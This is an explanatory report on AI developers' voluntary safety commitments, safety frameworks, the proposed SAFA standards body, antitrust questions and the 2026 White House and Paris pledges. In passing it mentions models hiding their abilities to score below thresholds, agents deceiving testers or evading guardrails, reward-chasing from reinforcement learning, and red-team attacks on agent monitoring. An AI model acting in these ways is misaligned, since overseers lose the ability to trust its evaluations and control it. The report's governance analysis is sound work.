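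Wang and colleagues want future commitments to require a standard progress report, for instance six months after signing. In February 2025, the G7 launched a similar voluntary questionnaire about safety practices, with answers published in full online. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had filed substantive answers. Meta, xAI and Mistral, all based in G7 countries, had not.

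### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise is easier to check because anyone can see whether a signatory published a framework by 10 February 2025.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* page (2024) added four signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. These were 01.AI and MiniMax from China, the American start-up Magic, and Nvidia, and they brought the total to twenty.

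An early version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that ten companies had finished frameworks around the time of the deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI had only a draft, and Nvidia had not yet published anything. Nvidia had published its framework by the time METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) came out in March, bringing the total to twelve, including xAI's draft.

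The count was still twelve when METR updated that report in December 2025. The later version of METR's list names 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as having published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on devices such as phones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both among the eight signatories, two in five of the total, that failed to honour the commitment.

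The eight include all three Chinese signatories, but also companies from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

Some of the eight could say that they don't build frontier AI as the text defines it. Samsung and IBM would have a reasonable case. The argument is weaker for Mistral and Z.ai, which compete in general-purpose models. Even a company with no frontier model could have published a page saying so.

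On 19 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that most of the original sixteen companies had fallen short of some part of the commitment, including Meta, which had published on time.

The most detailed examination, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), came at the end of that year. It scored the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

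Those scores are low, but the standard is severe, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field. It is fairer to compare the companies with one another. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 51%, nearly three times the median, so most companies could do much better by adopting practices already in other companies' frameworks.

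The Seoul commitments say that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Yet Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because the companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. They also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" about important steps like pausing development, and that it isn't clear who has the final say. They conclude that the documents work better as tools for a company's own planning than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

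Like Wang and colleagues, they scored what companies had written rather than what the companies did. A company may test its models thoroughly despite having a vague framework, or ignore a precise one.

### Disputed releases and missed dates

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British institute that access. Asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the responsible government department pointed to the new agreements reached in Seoul, which it said "speak for themselves". The institute later studied many frontier systems, so the failure Politico described was at least partly a delay.

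Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to paying subscribers and developers on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until mid-April. Google said the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had examined the model.

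The Seoul text requires an assessment before deployment and "public transparency" about how the company carries out its commitments, but it sets no deadline for the report, so Google could publish three weeks late without clearly breaking a rule. Its critics were still right about the practical effect, because anyone who wanted to know what the tests had found had to wait until people were already using the model. The promise is also weak if a company can avoid reporting by calling a widely available model experimental.

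xAI's record was less open to dispute. The company published a draft framework in February 2025 and set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. On 13 May, Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* that The Midas Project had noticed the company missed this deadline. xAI had also missed the earlier deadline it agreed with governments.

In July xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without a system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that it had run dangerous-capability evaluations. xAI had not published the results. It released its final framework and a model card for Grok 4 in August.

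A year after xAI finished its framework, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at the company that linked crossing a threshold to a release decision. They also found no data on whether xAI's models could do AI research.

### The 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered public documents, benchmark results and press reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F against fixed standards. Each expert could choose how to weight the indicators within an area, and not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the area results to get each company's overall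 grade.

The "Risk assessment" area is closest to pre-deployment testing. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard the company tries to draw those capabilities out, trials with human participants, outside testing before release, independent review of the company's evaluations, and bug bounties. "Safety frameworks" covers the documents companies promised at Seoul.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Seoul promise to publish |
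|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | Published |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | Published |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | Published |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | Signed, not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | Did not sign |
| xAI | F | D- | D | Published late |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F | F | F | Signed, not published |

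OpenAI slipped from a C+ in the previous edition, published in December 2025, while Meta rose from a D. xAI fell from a D to an F and did not return the survey, for the first time since the index began. OpenAI narrowly led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a wider range of outside testers.

These grades measure the quality of a company's safety practices, not whether it kept its promises. Z.ai broke its promise to publish a framework but still ranked above xAI, which eventually kept its own. Mistral broke the same promise as Z.ai but got a different grade for its framework, and the institute says Z.ai's grade largely reflects the regulations it faces in China. DeepSeek received a failing grade though it had signed nothing at Seoul.

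The index also shares the main weakness of the earlier studies. The institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it and often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. The survey helps, but only five of the nine companies returned it: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. These companies also have the five highest scores, perhaps because better companies are more willing to answer or because answering itself raises a company's grade.

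Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raises a different concern, that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and several of the experts on its panel share its worries. Mistral also told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral never published its promised framework.

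A panel with different views might have given higher grades, especially on "existential safety", where no company got more than a D+. It would have had less reason to disagree about what each company had published.

The reviewers' most serious finding about promises was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. The reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute that companies are now planning to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

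It is harder to say whether these companies have broken the Seoul commitments. They had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and a pledge that depends on what rivals do is clearly weaker. But the commitments allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, as Anthropic, for one, did. Arguably, it followed the wording of the commitments but gave up the part that would have constrained it most.

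### Which promises companies kept

Companies did best on promises to do visible things they already had a reason to do. All sixteen White House signatories reported their models' capabilities, which is also how they advertise them. All sixteen also counted as having joined a forum for sharing safety practices, because membership of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium was enough. Six of the eight companies with audio or image models sat on the steering committee of the body that writes the main technical standard for marking AI-made content, so they were promising to follow rules they had helped to write.

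Judging by what they published, the companies did worst on securing model weights, testing for every listed danger and sharing non-public information with governments. These promises were expensive, hard for outsiders to observe or likely to give someone else a say in the companies' decisions.

Part of this pattern comes from the way researchers measure it. A promise to do something in public is easy to keep and easy to prove, but a company that protects its model weights superbly and says nothing gets the same score as one that leaves them exposed. The same problem affects information sharing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum announced that its members had done so. They may well have kept this promise, but outsiders cannot tell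 because the Forum did not say which companies had shared what.

The promise to publish a framework avoids the problem, because a company that has published nothing has not kept it. Twelve of twenty signatories kept the promise, some of them late. Writing a framework costs a technology company little, so cost can't explain why the other eight didn't. Scrutiny probably explains more, since all six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 published, and they are among the developers that governments, journalists and customers watch most closely. The prospect of legal duties seems to have helped too. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached.

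Companies stand to lose the most from the promise to halt, and they stand to lose more as models become more capable and rivals catch up. They risked almost nothing by making it in 2024, because no company had a model it thought it might have to withhold. By 2026, several companies had such a model.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and describes voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design. It applies the political scientist Mark Bovens's test of accountability, which requires that others can observe what an organisation does, that a competent body can require the organisation to justify it, and that this body can impose consequences. The White House and Seoul commitments partly met the first condition. Neither gave anyone the power to demand an explanation or impose a penalty, so a company that abandoned a promise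 risked only its reputation.

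## The labs' plan for a shared standards body

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* under his own name on 14 July 2026. He proposed an organisation that would test every lab's frontier models and might eventually keep a dangerous one off the market. The White House and Seoul commitments had given nobody that power. About ten weeks later, journalists reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning such a body without the federal oversight Hassabis had wanted.

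### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis wants the United States to create a standards body that the federal government oversees and the industry mostly pays for. It would need enough funding to attract top researchers and buy the computing power for large-scale tests.

The body would first choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whether its developer was American or foreign and whether its weights were open or closed. Models below the thresholds, including most from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Unlike a rule based on training compute, this would cover a powerful model that was cheap to train. But a model could score below the thresholds if it hid its abilities or if its developer made little effort to draw them out.

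Labs would at first share their frontier models voluntarily, for review "up to 30 days before release", roughly as long as the European code of practice recommends. But Hassabis sets no minimum, so a lab could take part and still give the testers only a few days, as OpenAI gave SecureBio with Astra.

Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass it before release in the US market. Hassabis doesn't say which law would impose this requirement, who would judge that the assessment was ready, or how a lab could challenge a failing result.

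The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other high-risk areas, and federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help where national security was at stake. Testers would check AI agents for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. Hassabis suggests updating the tests roughly every quarter at first and dropping benchmarks that have become too easy for models. The labs would help develop the early tests, which is a weakness because a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. He therefore wants the body to build its own tests, which the labs would not see in advance.

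Some duties are much less strict. Hassabis proposes that labs be "encouraged" to publish model cards, vet key staff, protect their systems and fund safety research. Labs would also work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities found after release. A lab could still use a new model internally for months before any of this began, since the review is tied to release.

The most ambitious part of the plan, which takes up only half a sentence, is that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the labs if the situation became serious enough. Hassabis doesn't say what would trigger a slowdown or who would make the decision.

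Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that most of the body's board members would be independent, such as winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize). The rest would come from industry, government and the open-source community. He hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

The labs had a recent reason to favor a shared standards body. In June, the Commerce Department put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and spent about two and a half weeks negotiating their return, with no established procedure to follow. According to TechCentral, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed Hassabis's plan within a day, although Musk called it only "a good starting point for discussions". Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred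 a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. TechCentral also notes that the plan would have made the June dispute more predictable but would not have prevented it, because the government would keep its export-control powers.

### How FINRA works and where the comparison fails

Hassabis modelled his proposed standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit organisation that regulates American brokers. FINRA's power comes from federal law. Under the Securities Exchange Act, almost every broker that deals with the public must join a registered securities association, which in practice means FINRA. It has more than 3,000 member firms, and their fees pay for most of its work.

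FINRA writes rules for its members but must file them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator, which can reject or change them. FINRA's examiners inspect firms and can demand records and testimony. If they find a violation, a hearing panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm, and an expelled firm can no longer do business with the public. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't hold that power on its own.

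| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by law | Voluntary at first, then a required test | Undecided |
| Government role | SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | Federal oversight, agency not named | None |
| What it checks | Conduct of firms and their staff | Models before release | Undecided whether it tests models itself |
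| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None at first, later exclusion from the US market | Not set out |
| Appeals | Internal, then SEC, then courts | Not described | Not described |
| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | Not reported |

The comparison with FINRA holds for funding and, in Hassabis's version, for the idea of a government supervisor. It is weaker on enforcement. A broker can't leave FINRA and carry on as before, but a lab that left a voluntary body would lose little except prestige, which Hassabis told Axios he expects to attract members. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, as saying that "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." Wheeler says that comparable international bodies on banking and money laundering worked because ignoring them carried real penalties.

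The two bodies would also do different jobs. FINRA mostly polices how brokers treat their customers and doesn't decide whether a stock is safe enough to sell. Hassabis's proposed body would be structured like FINRA, but its compulsory test before a product reaches the market would be much closer to how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles medicines. Yet Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, had told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI".

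FINRA has more than 3,000 member brokers, so no single firm can do it much damage by threatening to leave. A body with perhaps half a dozen important members would be more vulnerable, since each would provide a large share of its money and much of its expertise. Compulsory membership would solve much of this problem, and a majority-independent board would help, depending on who appointed it.

Even FINRA's full set of powers doesn't guarantee good supervision. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA and its predecessor for decades, and neither caught his fraud, although the SEC missed it too. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role in governing AI but can't replace public oversight.

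The nuclear industry is a closer precedent in some ways. The Live Science opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* describes how American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Public support for nuclear power had fallen from 69% in 1977 to 46%, so one plant's failure had hurt every operator. AI companies are in a similar position if one lab's accident would discredit all of them. But nuclear operators also answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down, and inspectors can count nuclear material more easily than they can find a copied set of model weights.

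### How the plan lost its government overseer

The Trump administration seemed receptive at first. On 20 July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that it was considering an independent regulator to vet models with industry input. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA.

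The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. This draft is separate from Executive Order 14409, which covers government testing by agreement. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American technology publication The Information, says the draft stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. In that account, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November elections.

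Besides opposing the idea publicly, Zuckerberg apparently advised President Trump against it, as Gold (2026) reported on 14 September in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Meta would rather have each company take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to create it "without government oversight" and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

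Under the labs' plan, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how labs should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors. All four functions could be useful. Shared definitions of words such as "adequate" and "severe" would give auditors something to check. But an accredited auditor who found a serious problem might still have nobody to report it to who could stop a release.

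The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, already did some of this work. But some members doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models, and wanted to add more tests to its programme. They had not worked out how the two organisations would divide the work or avoid duplicating it.

Membership was also undecided. As in Hassabis's plan, SAFA would set the benchmarks used to decide which models need an assessment. But the planners expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round and include them later if their models became capable enough. Stan notes that the planners had not set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Without a law behind it, SAFA could presumably publish its findings, withdraw an accreditation or expel a member. It could fine a company only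 if the company had agreed to that in a contract.

The planners had made more progress on choosing people. For the leading jobs, they had discussed Krishnan, Condoleezza Rice, the investor David Friedberg and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advised CAISI. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, but 李 adds that they had not contacted everyone on the list. A scientific adviser who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, however well qualified, would be a poor fit for a body meant to judge OpenAI's models.

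SAFA had not launched by early December 2026, as far as public reporting shows. One news aggregator said it had, but neither the three companies nor any more reliable outlet confirmed this. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, still listed a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA among the ideas under discussion. On 30 November, OpenAI complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, a complaint it would have had less reason to make if SAFA were working. The labs had meanwhile signed a separate voluntary accord at the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports its milestones.

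### Who would write the rules and who would escape them

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Gomez has interests of his own, and Cohere's safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed. But his complaint doesn't depend on how careful Cohere is, because SAFA's founders would choose the benchmarks that decide when a smaller rival has to submit its models, and they could choose tests that suit their own models.

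Hassabis's answer is that a majority of the board would be independent. This would help if someone other than the founders picked the members, but the reports on SAFA don't say who would pick them.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, made a related charge about cost on 30 November, though he was responding to Amodei's plan for legislation rather than to SAFA. In Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, Sacks calls that plan "regulatory capture" because big labs can absorb fixed costs and start-ups can't. He says it wouldn't work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use. This argument is fairly weak against Hassabis's proposal, which exempts every model below the frontier. But the exemption is open to the reply that safety advocates make to Sacks, that small models can be dangerous too,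 especially when anyone can download and modify them.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for others to run, present the hardest practical problem. Hassabis would have labs fix critical flaws after release, but a developer can't repair or recall copies that people have already downloaded, so testing before release matters more for these models than for closed ones. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, today's cyber capabilities and much graver biological and nuclear threats could be present in open-source models beyond any government's control. Yet the planners expected to leave many open-source developers out of SAFA's first round, perhaps because their models were not yet at the frontier. Starting with the companies that already do the most testing would still be awkward, because it would delay testing of models that can't be recalled.

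Open-weight developers worry about being shut out as well as regulated. Some people in the industry told The Information that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and keep these developers from helping to set the standards. Hassabis's proposal gave open-weight developers seats on the board.

Hassabis wants the tests to apply to every frontier model regardless of origin, but TechCentral notes that he doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek or Zhipu submit theirs. A law requiring models to pass before entering the US market would give the body some leverage, because American cloud companies would probably refuse to host an untested model, but people could still download the weights. SAFA would lack even that leverage because it would have no law behind it.

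Hassabis hopes an American framework would grow into shared international standards. Chinese state media responded coldly to Amodei's September call for the labs to slow down together. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes *China Daily* as saying that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global." *China Daily* has an obvious interest in saying so, but it would be hard to persuade Chinese labs to adopt rules that three American competitors wrote without them.

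李 reports a more general doubt from someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, who thinks companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution, which may not solve the problem. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Forum, so the case for SAFA depends on its doing something the Forum can't, such as testing models itself or punishing a member.

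### The antitrust problem

US antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When companies set a technical standard together, courts usually weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. They are much harsher on agreements to produce less, so coordinating a slowdown is legally riskier than agreeing on how to test a model.

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI) and Google in a federal court in Northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Their main evidence is that Amodei published an essay on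 12 September calling for a coordinated slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day.

The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they accept a company's right to slow down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

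The plaintiffs will need stronger proof of an agreement than public praise for a competitor's essay. But the companies could not count on winning by arguing that the slowdown was for safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe. The labs' case for a joint slowdown looks similar, since they say that the race between them makes it hard to be careful.

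The labs disagree about whether they need protection. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He warned that this could be seen as "moat digging".

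The loss of federal oversight leaves SAFA more exposed to antitrust claims. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to an outside broker without telling him why. The Supreme Court let him sue under antitrust law, in part because the SEC had no power to review such a decision. Twelve years later, in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange*, the Court allowed the exchange to fix commission rates because the SEC supervised them. A body under a federal regulator, as Hassabis first proposed, might get similar protection if Congress gave that regulator the right powers. SAFA would not have that protection if it excluded a rival or asked its members to stop training.

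The body could still safely publish a test protocol, accredit auditors and define what counts as an incident, provided that the process is open and companies remain free to make their own release decisions. This is ordinary work for a standards organisation. Fladgate notes that Musk proposed having competing labs test each other's models before release, which would give rivals a close look at unreleased products. A neutral body might reduce that risk.

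### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's objection

While SAFA was still a plan, OpenAI proposed a different kind of shared rule. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that labs should agree on limits to how capable their models become. OpenAI's leaders took up his idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for labs to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

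The suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. If *pᵢ* is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*, and perplexity = e^loss.

Lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of about 0.69.

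The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities appear in cybersecurity and mathematics, and an upgrade to a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another. Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

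That uncertainty is the best argument for his approach. A benchmark can detect only the abilities someone thought to test, whereas loss tracks the general process from which new abilities emerge. Developers can also measure loss during training, long before a standards body receives a finished model. Pachocki wants labs to promise not to cross a first limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a method that succeeds today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

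Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that loss covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

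IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

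Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure once it became a target. A limit that applied only to pretraining could push labs towards reinforcement learning, the kind of training most likely to produce misbehaviour. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase points or pursue the wrong goals.

Pachocki had anticipated part of this. Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses he acknowledged, including that perplexity doesn't account for step-by-step reasoning and that labs measure it on different datasets. OpenAI proposes using it "alongside other evaluations", so the two companies are closer than the exchange suggests. They disagree about how much it should count. Kaplan would rather combine capability benchmarks taken after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors working inside the labs,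 and a waiting period before a lab uses a new model to build its successor.

Both measures may still be better than training compute. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them far less, so a rule based on compute could miss very capable models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who made a similar point. Much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently, which lowers a model's loss without adding to the compute total.

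OpenAI's statement of 30 November doesn't specify a number for the first limit, who would verify labs' figures, or what would happen to a lab that crossed the limit. A body like SAFA could verify the figures, but an agreement among competitors to stop at a common limit would invite the same antitrust claim made in the September lawsuit. Kaplan says labs could adopt the limits "individually", and the plaintiffs say they accept that kind of restraint.

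## The 2026 pledges and the outside evaluators they rely on

AI companies signed two more public pledges in autumn 2026, one at the White House in September and one in Paris in November. Both rely on outside evaluators to check the companies' work. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed on terms for such evaluators to work inside their companies, and the value of the pledges depends largely on those terms.

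### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 and 2024 commitments.

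The accord is one page long. Under it, every company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
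3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

National Law Review points out that banks and public companies have long managed risk in this way. The auditor examines whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", which doesn't establish that they are adequate. For example, a monitor designed to read one in every hundred actions a company's AI agents take is operating as intended if it reliably does so, even if that is far too few. The accord also sets no test that a model must pass and no level of capability at which a company must hold a model back. The clause on hacking comes closest, because it describes a result the controls should achieve.

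An audit of controls can still catch dangers that a pre-release test would miss. For example, an auditor attacking OpenAI's containment and monitoring before the Hugging Face breach might have found the weakness. METR had done this kind of work at Anthropic in March, when a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

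The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise the companies. National Law Review adds that it doesn't name the auditors, set standards for their independence, prescribe their methods or require anyone to publish the results. It also doesn't specify what a board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. The text sets no deadlines, and any milestones officials have since discussed with the companies are not part of it.

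The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could fill some of these gaps. The text also suggests that the four steps might eventually become legal requirements. That suggestion commits nobody to anything, but Congress could use the pledges as a description of the duties the companies consider reasonable. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise to carry out the steps whether or not the law requires them. A signatory will therefore find it awkward to argue later that a law requiring the same steps is unworkable.

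### The Paris call

The Paris call for AI safety and security came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron convened on 9 November. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the list of signatories released by the Canadian prime minister's office. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed. So did ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations also signed, including SaferAI and LawZero.

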